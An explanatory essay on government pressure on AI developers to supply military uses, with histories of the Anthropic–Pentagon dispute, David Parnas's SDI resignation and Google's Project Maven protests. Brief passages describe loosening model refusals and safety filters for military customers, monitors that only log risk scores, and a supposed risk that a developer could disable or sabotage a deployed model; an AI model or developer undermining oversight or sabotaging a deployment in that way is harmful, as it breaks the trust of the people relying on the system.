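# Pressure on AI Developers to Weaponize Their Systems, and How Staff Respond by Speaking Out or Resigning

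## What it means to weaponize an AI system, and what staff can do about it

AI companies now sell armed forces much the same models they sell to businesses. To weaponize an AI system is to adapt or supply it for finding, selecting or attacking targets, or for surveillance used to coerce people. Governments have pressed developers to allow such uses, sometimes against the developers' own earlier promises, and some of the people who build the systems have objected by writing letters, leaking information, refusing work or resigning. The dispute goes back at least to the missile defence software of the 1980s. It has intensified since July 2025, when the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office of the US Department of Defense (which the administration has called the Department of War since that September) announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI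 and xAI. The office said the work would cover warfighting, intelligence and ordinary business systems (CDAO, 2025).

### One model, many uses

A missile's guidance software does one job, but a large language model can attempt almost any task that a person can put into words. Such models, including those behind Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, gain this ability by learning patterns from an enormous quantity of text. The same model can draft an email, summarise three hundred intelligence reports, or rank targets from a list of sites, using notes on what each contains to judge which matter most to an enemy's air defences. Only the data, the instructions and the surrounding software change from one use to another.

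Demonstrations by Palantir, a data-analysis company that supplies the US military, illustrate how this works in practice. NDTV, relaying a report in Wired, described one in which the software alerts an analyst to unusual enemy activity in radar or satellite images. The analyst asks a chatbot what unit it might be, and the chatbot answers that the equipment fits an armoured battalion. The analyst can send a drone for more pictures, then ask for "courses of action", and the options include an airstrike and long-range artillery. The chatbot does the same kinds of work here as it does in an insurance office: reading, inference and drafting.

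A sale may weaponize a system without any change to its code, and the contract may be the most important document. Developers publish usage policies that set out what customers may do with a model, and they can loosen these rules for a particular buyer. In a lawsuit between Anthropic and the government, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that by January 2026 Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon's suppliers allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, with fewer restrictions than ordinary customers faced. The policy still forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

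### Hosting, decision support, safety filters and autonomous weapons

Public argument tends to run together four activities that involve a developer's staff in very different ways.

Cloud hosting means renting out storage and computing power. The customer brings its own data and often its own programs, and the host may know little about either. The host and the AI developer can be different firms. According to AI News, Anthropic needs approval from the government and its cloud provider, Amazon Web Services, to update the Claude models that the military uses. Staff at hosting companies have still objected to hosting contracts. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) cites a 2022 letter in which Google and Amazon workers urged their employers to cancel a contract with Israel because they feared customers would use the services against Palestinians. A defender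 of these contracts can answer that the same servers hold payrolls and hospital records, but the objectors' point is that surveillance programs need servers too.

Decision support is AI that analyses data or proposes actions, including targets, while a person makes the formal decision. The leading American example is Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining satellite, surveillance and other intelligence. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, ten times as many as they could have struck before. OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to U.S. campaign in Iran* reports that Anthropic's model was central to that effort. Officers value the labour saved as well as the speed. In *Beyond Targeting*,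 Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) describe a demonstration in which an Army corps used 20 people to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. They also quote Admiral Brad Cooper's assurance that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

The value of that assurance depends on what the human has time to do. A thousand targets in a day is an average of one every 86 seconds. Many people work in parallel, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on a given strike, but a tool that staff officers prize for its speed is bound to leave less time for a person to check its output.

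Changing a model's refusals or safety filters, by contrast, does involve the developer's engineers altering the system. Developers train models to decline some requests, and they run separate programs that monitor conversations for signs of harm and can sometimes intervene. Anthropic makes a version of Claude for national security customers, called Claude Gov. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Claude Gov's monitoring program cannot intervene and only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot read. Anthropic advertises that these models "refuse less when engaging with classified information". Customers can have innocent reasons for wanting fewer refusals. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial Claude refused some of its prompts, presumably because a question about controlling a disease can look like a question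 about spreading one, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. A request is harder to judge when it comes after the sale, from a customer whose purposes are secret. Jacob Krell, an analyst at the security firm Suzu Labs, told ClearanceJobs that Google's 2026 agreement lets the Pentagon request changes to safety filters and gives Google no veto over how the government uses the technology.

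An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), explains that a person switches the weapon on, and its sensors then trigger the attack when something nearby matches a general "target profile", such as the shape or radar signature of a type of vehicle. The user therefore does not choose the particular target or the exact moment. An autonomous weapon need not use AI. Landmines fit the definition, as do some of the guns that defend ships against missiles. The ICRC does not count software that advises a person as an autonomous weapon where a human decides, even if the software's output feeds a weapon.

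The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 uses nearly the same definition and adds two categories that keep more human control. With an operator-supervised weapon, a person can watch the engagement and halt it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that a person has selected. All of these weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". But the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that a commander can exercise that judgment in deciding to deploy the weapon, which may then operate alone. The Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that, contrary to many news reports, US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. In April 2026 there was no public sign that the Pentagon was running Claude or any comparable model inside such a weapon.

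The line between advice and autonomy is thinner than these definitions suggest. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius drones made by the defence company Anduril. They can apparently carry out a whole mission unaided, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision on each attack. Only that procedure kept the drones out of the autonomous category, and a military can change it. The same is true of targeting software. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande propose that the Pentagon count software that picks targets and directs the force as a weapon in its own right if it can act without further intervention by an operator. Under their definition, a developer that had agreed only to decision support could become the supplier of an autonomous weapon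 if its customer dropped the approval step.

### Why the developer loses sight of the model

A developer normally cannot notice such a change in a classified deployment, where the customer receives a copy of the trained model and runs it on secret government networks with no connection to the public internet. On an ordinary commercial service, customers' requests pass through computers that the developer or its partners run, so the developer can look for misuse and cut a customer off.

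In Anthropic's lawsuit, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that the company's role ends once it provides the model. Anthropic cannot read the military's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To update the model, it has to train a replacement rather than issue a patch, and the Pentagon and the cloud providers test the replacement before anyone may use it. The usage policy still applies, but only as a contract term, because Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it and cannot directly see a breach.

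In April 2026, Google employees asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to turn down all classified work. Their main argument, in a letter reported by The Next Web, was that harmful uses might otherwise occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". Officials have worried about the opposite. A Pentagon memorandum of March 2026 warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but the court found nothing in the record to explain how it could. The two fears are hard to reconcile, because a company that cannot reach its model cannot police it, and cannot sabotage it either unless someone planted a flaw during training. Any influence staff have over a classified deployment comes mostly before delivery.

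### Where the pressure comes from

Four things push developers toward this work: revenue, fear of losing ground to rivals, government threats, and the argument that democracies need the best military AI. The direct revenue can be modest. A contract capped at $200 million is small next to the $240 billion backlog of orders that Pichai cited in 2026, according to The Next Web, though a supplier in good standing can also sell to the rest of the government. Officials can use rivalry to put pressure on any company that wants conditions. At a meeting in February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from" who had never raised its concerns. Two months later Google signed a classified agreement that was reportedly more permissive than OpenAI's, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*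 (2026). Hegseth had issued an order in January requiring AI contracts to permit "any lawful use", whatever the developer's usage policy says. At the February meeting, he said that if Anthropic did not agree, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, meaning a danger to national security that can be shut out of defence contracts, or else might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide its services without the restrictions.

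Unlike the other three arguments, the argument about democracies is one that many people inside the companies believe. While refusing the Pentagon's terms, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that he believed deeply in the "existential importance" of AI for defending democratic countries against autocratic ones. Bondar and Mande argue on military grounds that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine and learning from every engagement, so "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". They add that machines can take risks in place of people. After a US fighter went down over Iran in April 2026, 155 aircraft took part in the effort to bring home its crew of two. These are serious reasons for a developer to supply a democratic state's armed forces, but they are much less useful for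 deciding which uses it should allow. Amodei accepted the general case and still refused two particular uses.

### What staff can do

The economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* gave the standard terms for a dissatisfied employee's choice between leaving (exit) and staying to try to change things (voice). *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) applied the idea to AI researchers and emphasised their bargaining power, since they were scarce and expensive to replace. It opens with advice from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, that researchers who dislike a company's conduct should "vote with their feet". Hirschman was more ambivalent about exit. Employees' complaints carry more weight when they could leave, but the people who care most are often the first to go, and management then hears less criticism from those who remain.

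Staff have several options, listed here roughly from least to most demanding. They can object internally, by raising a question at a staff meeting or sending a manager a memo. This is fairly safe for the employee, but managers can ignore it with little risk. Refusing an assignment puts the employee's standing at risk. It works best when the project needs that person's skills, as in retraining a model to refuse less. It scarcely works against the sale of an unchanged model, because the research staff have no task to refuse. A petition shows that many employees object, and usually names them. About 3,000 Google employees signed one in 2018 against Project Maven, an early Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage, and close to 600 people signed the April 2026 petition, according to Fortune (2026). Union action, from bargaining to strikes, takes months of organising and may cost employees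 pay, and Belfield found that formal union membership was low in technology companies. Collective action has still drawn large numbers there, as in November 2018, when some 20,000 Google staff and contractors walked out over sexual harassment.

The remaining options are to take the matter outside the organization or to leave. An employee can report to an authority, such as a regulator or an inspector general, but the law protects only some of these reports. Going to the press reaches more people but can lead to dismissal, a lawsuit or, if the material is classified, prosecution. Employees who resign quietly lose their salary, often their unvested shares, and any say in what happens next. Those who resign in protest, publicly objecting to an employer's decision, lose the same things and may also alarm future employers or breach a non-disparagement clause, a contract term that forbids criticism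 of the company.

This ranking depends on the person. A well-known researcher with three job offers may risk less by resigning than a junior colleague on a work visa would by signing a petition. Leaking military secrets can have far worse personal consequences than any resignation.

In Hirschman's terms, someone who resigns in protest uses exit as a form of voice, but can do it only once and afterwards speaks as an outsider. People who threaten to withdraw cooperation avoid this drawback because they can still offer to cooperate in return for a change. In April 2018, for example, fifty researchers pledged to boycott the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology over a suspected autonomous-weapons project with an arms company. Belfield records that the institute soon made clear it would not work on such weapons.

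Protest resignation and whistleblowing rest on different claims, although people often describe the first as the second and the two can coincide. A whistleblower is an insider who discloses suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. Whistleblowers usually allege that somebody has broken a rule or concealed a hazard, and they need evidence of it. A person who resigns in protest often concedes that the employer's decision is lawful but says it is wrong. Much of what AI staff object to is of this second kind. An agreement that permits any lawful use is not itself an offence, and Amodei's complaint about surveillance was that AI makes possible things "that existing law was not written to address". Secrecy also limits the evidence staff can obtain. If someone misused a model on a classified network, the most likely witnesses would be soldiers, officials and contractors, while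 the developer's own engineers would know little beyond the terms of the contract.

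## David Parnas and missile defence, 1985: is leaving right if someone else will do the work?

The software engineer David Parnas resigned from a Pentagon advisory panel on 28 June 1985, both to protest against a lawful programme and to warn the public about a danger. His evidence concerned the general properties of software, so he could publish it without disclosing anything classified. His critics could not easily dismiss him as a pacifist, because he had worked for years on software for military aircraft and wrote that he had no objection to weapons development in general.

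The programme was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which newspapers called Star Wars. In March 1983 President Reagan had asked scientists for a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The planners proposed a network of sensors and weapons, many in orbit, that would shoot down Soviet missiles on their way to the United States. In May 1985 the programme's managers invited Parnas to join a ten-member panel on the software that would run the battle, at $1,000 a day. In *Warum ich an SDI nicht mitarbeite* (1987), he recalled them telling him that SDI was a way out of the arms race. He left within two months. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel* that he was the first scientist known to have quit the programme.

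The panel's report, the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985), describes the problem. A missile fires its engines for only a few minutes, then releases about ten warheads, perhaps with decoys, which coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. The last chance to hit them may last as little as 40 seconds. In that time computers would have to track every object, tell warheads from decoys, assign weapons to targets and check whether each shot had worked.

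### Why Parnas thought nobody could trust the software

Parnas sent eight short essays with his letter of resignation. Parnas (1985) begins his argument in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* by explaining why software fails more often than bridges do. A bridge bends slightly more under a slightly heavier load, so an engineer who has tested it at a few loads can trust it at the loads in between. A program may do something entirely different when one input changes by the smallest possible amount. Testers could try every state of the simpler digital devices that came before computers, and they can still check a computer's circuits because these consist largely of small units repeated many times. A large program has far too many states to test and very little repetition. Sixty independent yes-or-no conditions have more than a billion billion combinations, and testing a million of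 them every second would take about 36,500 years.

Parnas explained that programmers nevertheless produce useful software by trial and error. They release a program, wait for it to fail, and repair it. The Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter to fix software, and in Vietnam the trucks that carried army computers had debugging notes on their walls. He argued that SDI's programmers would not be able to work this way.

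The first difficulty was the specification, the statement of what a program has to do. Software that aims a weapon contains assumptions about how the target moves and how it looks to a sensor. The Soviet Union would decide both, and could change them on the day of the attack. So a program could match its specification and still fail because the specification described the wrong missiles. Testing could not reveal the mistake, since nobody could stage a realistic nuclear attack. Even small changes to military aircraft software went through ground tests and then test flights, and faults still appeared in combat. A real attack would be over before anyone could find and correct a fault.

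Engineers build systems that keep working when some parts fail. Parnas had seen them succeed only when the designers could predict the likely failures from experience, failures were rare and independent, the system had spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting damage. He thought none of these conditions held for a battle in which the enemy would be trying to destroy the sensors and computers.

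He then asked whether research could close the gap. Since the late 1970s he had led a Navy project to rebuild one real-time program with the best academic methods. It was supposed to take two to four years and was still going in 1985. Artificial intelligence at the time mostly copied human experts' rules of thumb, but no expert could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight. Mathematical proof looked more promising, but the proofs Parnas had seen covered programs of fewer than 500 lines, and a proof shows only that a program meets its specification. Proofs can now cover much larger programs. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia published a machine-checked proof for an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines. But the specification for a missile defence would still have to anticipate what an enemy will build, and a proof cannot check whether it does.

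Parnas concluded that the SDI software might work, but that the government would have no good reason to believe it would. In *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software* (1986), he argued that a country that cannot trust its missile defence cannot give up deterrence, so SDI would not achieve what Reagan had asked for.

### The panel's reply, and what became of the programme

The colleagues who stayed, known as the Eastport Study Group, delivered their report in December 1985 and thanked Parnas in it. They conceded that the software would contain errors, that a full-scale test was impossible short of war, and that neither program proofs nor artificial intelligence would be enough on their own. They also judged that the contractors' designs they had seen were not feasible. The contractors had chosen the sensors and weapons first and treated battle management as an extra that would take less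 than five per cent of the cost. But the group concluded that the software could be built with technology that could exist in several years, provided the designers chose a looser architecture.

In the contractors' designs, every part of the system relied on one shared picture of the battle. The panel preferred small groups of satellites that mostly acted alone. Two groups might sometimes fire at the same warhead, but the panel estimated that tight coordination improved performance by only about 20 per cent. With independent groups, testers could infer how the whole system would perform from trials of its parts, as they already did with America's nuclear missiles. If a type of missile hits its target in 16 trials out of 20, planners can expect about 80 per cent of them to hit in a war, because a fault in one does not normally cause a fault in another. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the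 Challenge of SDI Battle Management* similarly argued that many small computers with separate programs would be less exposed to a catastrophic failure than a single central one.

The case for a decentralised defence depends on whether its parts would fail independently. Suppose, with invented figures, that three layers of defence each stop 80 per cent of the warheads that reach them. If their failures are unrelated, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent, get through, which is 80 warheads out of 10,000. If the same decoy trick fools the recognition software in every layer, the warheads that get past the first layer get past the others too, and 2,000 arrive. Satellites that run the same program share its mistakes, however loosely they are connected. Decentralisation therefore protects well against random breakdowns, but much less well against an opponent looking for a flaw that all the parts share.

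The defenders' better reply was that an imperfect shield could still be useful. The panel expected early versions to make Soviet planners less certain that an attack would succeed. Supporters of SDI research who met in Washington in November 1985 also argued that a sufficiently effective defence could make an attack less likely (the Online Ethics Center reproduces part of their statement). Parnas's essays show that the shield could not replace deterrence, which the president had promised it would do, but they leave open whether the shield could add to deterrence.

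Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group critical of military computing, arranged a debate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1985 between Parnas and his former colleagues. The computer scientist Kevin Bowyer later built a short teaching module around the debate, which he described in *“Star Wars” Revisited* (2002). He found Parnas's technical argument essentially correct. In Bowyer's view, the panel member Charles Seitz argued that engineers could build something useful but did not explain how they would test whether it met the requirements. Bowyer added that a defence against a handful of missiles is more plausible, because its builders could give it a lot of spare capacity.

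The programme carried on without Parnas. The Department of Defense's *Report to Congress on SDI 1986* (1986) defended a request for $4.8 billion for the next fiscal year. The Clinton administration renamed the organisation in 1993 and turned to more limited defences, and the United States never deployed the shield that Reagan had described. Bowyer cites an estimate that the country had spent about $100 billion on missile defence by 2001. He also reports that six of 20 attempts in 15 years to hit a missile in flight succeeded, and that there was no real attempt against a target that used decoys or evasion. This record fits Parnas's prediction but doesn't prove it, since the Cold War ended before anyone had to write the complete software. Some of Reagan's supporters credit SDI with helping to break the Soviet Union, which spent money trying to respond. If they are right, the programme had some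 value even if Parnas was right that its software could never be trusted.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

Two well-known scientists had already withdrawn from weapons work for moral rather than technical reasons. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns during the war, and a researcher at an aircraft company later asked him for a copy of a wartime paper for work on guided missiles. Wiener replied that the researcher could ask the government for it, but that after Hiroshima and Nagasaki he no longer considered it innocent to supply such information. He published his refusal in the *Atlantic Monthly* in January 1947 as "A Scientist Rebels". The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, because he feared that Germany would get one first, and he left at the end of 1944 after learning that the Germans had given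 up. He did not tell his colleagues why, at the request of the security officers, but he later gave his account in "Leaving the Bomb Project" (1985).

Neither Wiener nor Rotblat could have expected to stop the weapons work. Wiener had himself said where else his paper could be found, and the Manhattan Project tested its first bomb about seven months after Rotblat left. People often object to resigning on the grounds that someone else will do the work, so the person who leaves loses a salary without changing the outcome.

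The objection that someone else will do the work was largely irrelevant to Parnas, because he believed that no replacement could finish the job either. He gave the programme advice and the use of his reputation, and although the Pentagon could fill his seat, nobody else could supply his opinion. He explained his reasons for acting in *SDI: A Violation of Professional Responsibility* (1988). A Stanford University summary reduces them to three rules: professionals answer for their own actions, cannot ignore ethics, and must make sure that they are solving a real problem. The last rule counted most against SDI. Colleagues who knew that the system Reagan had described was not real told Parnas that the money was good for their laboratories. He doubted that this was honest towards the taxpayers who were paying for a shield, and from long experience he also doubted that the Pentagon was any good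 at choosing research. Danny Cohen, the panel's chairman, disagreed with him about where a professional's duty lay, and their opposing essays appeared together in Cohen and Parnas's *SDI* (1987).

Most engineers are in a different position from Parnas, because the system they object to will probably work. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the standard example of their problem in "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry, cannot find a job and has small children to support. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague says that the work will continue whatever George does, and that if he refuses, the post will go to a man without such scruples, who will push the research along faster. Anyone who judges actions only by their results should apparently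 tell George to accept.

Williams thought George should not take the job. He argued that a theory that makes George as responsible for the other man's research as for his own requires him to drop his deepest convictions whenever other people's plans mean that doing so would produce a better outcome. George would then lose his integrity, by which Williams meant the connection between what a person does and what that person cares about. Williams did not claim that integrity always outweighs the consequences. In another of his examples, a captain will have twenty captives shot unless a visitor named Jim shoots one of them, and Williams thought Jim probably should.

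Jonathan Glover considered the problem in terms of consequences in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). He separated two excuses that are easy to confuse. One is that a single person's share is too small to matter. Glover imagined a hundred bandits who each steal one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week, feeling guilty, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, yet the whole village goes hungry again, and Glover held each bandit responsible for a hundredth of the harm. An engineer who wrote one of several hundred modules is in the same position as each bandit.

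The other excuse is that somebody else will do exactly the same thing, and Glover took it more seriously. If it is true, refusing does not help the victims. He looked for an answer in the side effects of refusing, including its influence on other people. He was wary of the absolute rule, which he took from the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, that evil may enter the world but not through me. A person who follows it strictly may avoid doing wrong personally but leave others worse off.

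An argument from complicity tries to show that the replaceable person is still to blame. Suppose ten programmers are each able and willing to write a harmful piece of software. If "someone else would have written it" excuses the one who does, it would have excused any of the others too, and no one is to blame for the harm. That is hard to accept, so it seems people can share in a wrong without changing the outcome. I think this gives the programmer a sound reason not to write the software, but refusing does not make anyone safer, and the argument has no force for a programmer who believes the work is justified.

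### Staying inside, and leaving loudly

The case for staying starts from George's zealous rival. A careful person on the inside can slow a bad plan or improve it, and Demis Hassabis's more recent defence of a "seat at the table" rests on the same idea. Parnas's panel offers some evidence for it, because his colleagues stayed. They told the Pentagon that its contractors' designs would not work, and the programme's managers agreed that battle management might prove the hardest part of the project. The panel had real influence over how to build the system but much less over whether to build it, since its instructions were to devise a computing response and recommend research.

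Staying on the panel also made a member's support for the programme less convincing to outsiders. Parnas pointed out that every member stood to profit if the programme continued. Soon after Parnas resigned, Seitz told the Los Angeles Times that he was not convinced "that it's either feasible or infeasible", and later that year he argued in public that it was feasible. He may simply have learned more in between, but outsiders could not tell, so they had less reason to trust a paid insider's endorsement even if it was sincere. Staying is most useful when a person has the power to stop what they object to and has decided beforehand what would be a reason to leave. Rotblat had such a reason because he had joined the atomic bomb project out of fear that Germany would build a bomb, and he could leave once that fear was gone.

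Parnas's resignation was surprising because he had worked on weapon-delivery software himself, so the public could learn more from it than from a refusal by someone who opposed all weapons. He also gave reasons that other experts could check, and he repeated them to Congress that December, as Gordon (1985) reported in *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*. Rotblat left Los Alamos silently, so his colleagues there learned nothing from his departure.

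Other scientists refused SDI money collectively. The Scientist's *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program* reports that 21 Nobel laureates signed a pledge against it. The funding requests show that the programme continued despite this publicity. Parnas expected to lose all his military contracts at once for speaking out, but he said in *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (1987) that this did not happen. However, he was a professor giving up a part-time consultancy, and an engineer who depends on one employer has more to lose.

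### A worked example

In an invented example, an engineer who works on targeting software believes that her work over the next year will lead to 40 mistaken strikes that would not happen if her job stayed empty. If she counts only her own contribution, leaving prevents all 40.

Suppose her employer replaces her after one month with someone who gets 90 per cent as much done. The replacement's work leads to 40 × 11/12 × 0.9 = 33 mistaken strikes, so her leaving prevents seven. If the replacement also skips safety checks that she would have insisted on, and this causes ten more, the total rises to 43 and her leaving makes things slightly worse, as in George's case.

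The result changes when skills are scarce. If the employer needs nine months to find a replacement who works half as well, that person adds only 40 × 3/12 × 0.5 = 5 mistaken strikes in the year, so leaving prevents 35.

Any effect on other people also matters. In the example of the careless replacement, suppose the company is also planning a separate feature that would cause 200 mistaken strikes. If a public resignation would make the company 10 percentage points more likely to cancel that feature than her arguments from inside would, resigning would prevent 20 more of those strikes on average.

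| Situation | If she stays | If she leaves | Effect of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary replacement | 40 | 33 | 7 fewer |
| Careless replacement | 40 | 43 | 3 more |
| Scarce skills | 40 | 5 | 35 fewer |
| Careless replacement, but her exit moves the company | 40 | 43, with 20 fewer elsewhere | 17 fewer |

In the last case, resigning and staying come out equal if resigning raises the chance of cancellation by just 1.5 percentage points more than staying would. Nobody can estimate a difference that small in advance, so two honest engineers with the same facts may reasonably choose differently. A colleague who expects the software to prevent more mistaken strikes than it causes would make the 40 negative, and would see an empty post as the harmful outcome.

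Resignations also delay the work more when people leave together. An employer that can replace one specialist in a month may need a year to replace ten, because they all come from the same small pool, and anyone it hires from another weapons laboratory leaves a gap there. Staff do not have this leverage over software that is already finished. If the army can run the program without the engineer, her staying would add little harm, and the remaining consideration is how her leaving would affect everyone else.

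## Project Maven at Google and Clarifai, 2017 to 2019

In 2018 several thousand Google employees objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, and within three months the company announced that it would not renew its contract. Staff at Clarifai, a start-up of about a hundred people that also worked on Maven, raised similar objections, but the company continued the work. Maven later grew into the targeting software that US forces used against Iran in 2026.

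### What the software did with drone video

Robert Work, then the deputy defense secretary, founded Maven in April 2017 with a memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). He wanted a small team to bring machine learning into military intelligence, beginning with video from drones used against the Islamic State. The team had to supply software to detect and classify objects and alert an analyst.

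The Pentagon had far more drone video than people could watch. According to the national-security analyst Gregory Allen (2017), a team working around the clock got through only a fraction of what one drone recorded, and much of the work was counting cars and people on a screen and typing the totals into a spreadsheet. But the footage could be very valuable because, after a roadside bomb went off, analysts could rewind the video to see who had planted it and where that person had come from.

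People labelled more than 150,000 images to train Maven's neural network (a program that adjusts itself until its answers match the labels), which then searched new footage for the same kinds of object. Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran the project, said in a 2017 talk that the first version would concentrate on 38 classes of object. He hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*.

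A decision to attack can depend on a box that software has drawn around a lorry on a screen, although the box doesn't itself start an attack. An analyst may follow the lorry to a house, compare the house with other intelligence and pass its location to a commander, who decides whether it is a lawful target. If the software has missed a child in the yard, or marked a farm vehicle as a military one, somebody further along has to notice the mistake. Cukor said that AI "will not be selecting a target" any time soon, and in the same talk he said that people and computers together would "increase the ability of weapon systems to detect objects". The two statements are compatible, and much of the later argument at Google was about which of them mattered more.

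The early software was poor. Allen wrote in December 2017 that its users praised it strongly, but Katrina Manson's 2026 book on Maven describes special operators in Somalia who found the first algorithms useless and disconnected them. In a review of the book, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus (2026) adds that more than half of the detections were still wrong after the operators began to find the software somewhat useful. During one live raid, though, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. Manson's account is probably more reliable than Allen's, because she had hundreds of interviews and years of hindsight, while he was writing within weeks of the first deployment.

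### What Google hoped to earn

Google won its part of the work in September 2017 through ECS Federal, a Virginia contractor. The terms kept Google's name out of any announcement unless Google agreed. Internal emails put the whole deal at $25 million to $30 million, with $15 million going to Google over 18 months, according to The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018). Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, later told staff that the contract was "only" for $9 million.

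Aileen Black, of the defence sales team, wrote that as the programme grew, "spend is budgeted at 250 M per year". The Intercept took this to be revenue that Google expected for itself, but it could also mean the Pentagon's budget for the whole programme, of which Google would have received a share. The sales team saw the first contract as a way into a larger business. Black linked the contract to the Pentagon's plan to move its data to commercial cloud services, apparently meaning the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract, worth up to $10 billion over ten years. The Pentagon was also speeding up Google's security certification, which Black called "priceless".

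Google's plans went beyond labelling lorries. Quartz, citing emails that Gizmodo had obtained, described a pitch for a "Google-earth-like" surveillance tool that would let users click on a building to see everything associated with it, and follow vehicles and crowds across a whole city.

The people selling the project expected bad publicity. Fei-Fei Li, chief scientist of Google's cloud business, warned colleagues that the subject was "red meat to the media". Black thought the news would get out eventually and asked whether Google should release it on its own terms, but the company made no announcement.

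### Discovery, the letter and the resignations

Word of the contract spread among Google's staff in late February 2018, and Gizmodo and The Intercept reported it in early March. Google answered that the military would use the technology only "on unclassified data", according to Fortune (2018), and that the software flagged images for people to review. It also said that it was supplying open-source software, which the Pentagon could have used without Google's help. The leaked records weaken this version of the argument that someone else will do the work. Google's engineers had visited an air force base in California to meet the analysts who would use the product, kept improving it with the military, and were considering harder uses than detection. The Pentagon could have downloaded the open-source software for free, so it was presumably paying for the engineers' work.

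Employees wrote to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, that "Google should not be in the business of war". Their letter, which IT-Online (2018) reprinted, asked Pichai to cancel Maven and to publish a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. The New York Times reported more than 3,100 signatures in early April, and Gizmodo (2018) reported nearly 4,000 by mid-May. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had more than 80,000 employees, so about one in twenty had signed.

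Gizmodo also reported that about a dozen employees were resigning, and that many had explained why in a document staff passed around. Some thought that people, not algorithms, should do work that could lead to killing. Others opposed any military work by Google or had lost confidence in executives who no longer seemed to listen. One had objected internally, then decided that leaving was "the strongest possible statement".

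Gizmodo's sources spoke anonymously. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, has since discussed it under her own name, including in journalist Beatrice Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026). Laura Nolan said it was unsurprising that people who build a general-purpose technology feel uneasy when they suddenly find themselves working for a defence contractor.

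On 1 June Greene told her staff that Google would let the contract lapse in March 2019. The objectors' letter had asked for immediate cancellation, but work for the Pentagon went on for another nine months. The Intercept (2018) reported that the company had not promised to turn down other military AI contracts.

### What moved Google's managers

Greene said at the meeting that Google would not choose to pursue Maven today because the backlash had been terrible for the company, according to Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018), which quotes Gizmodo. This is the best available evidence about the decision, but it is thin because it rests on three unnamed people who heard her speak. Engadget's *Google reportedly won’t renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018) gives the same explanation but relies on the same three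 people, so it is not independent support. It is also unclear whether "backlash" referred to the letter, the resignations, the press coverage or the separate letter signed by 700 academics.

In mid-May, with nearly 4,000 signatures collected and the resignations under way, Gizmodo reported little sign that Google was wavering. The Intercept published the emails about $250 million on 31 May, the day before Greene's announcement. Google had already told The New York Times that week that its forthcoming AI principles would rule out the use of AI in weaponry, so managers had probably begun to change course before The Intercept's story appeared.

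The resignations and the letter harmed Google more through news coverage than through lost staff. Losing a dozen people out of 80,000 can't have damaged its ability to label drone video, but Google depends on the goodwill of the people who use its products. Li had worried about bad publicity in September 2017, months before any employee protested.

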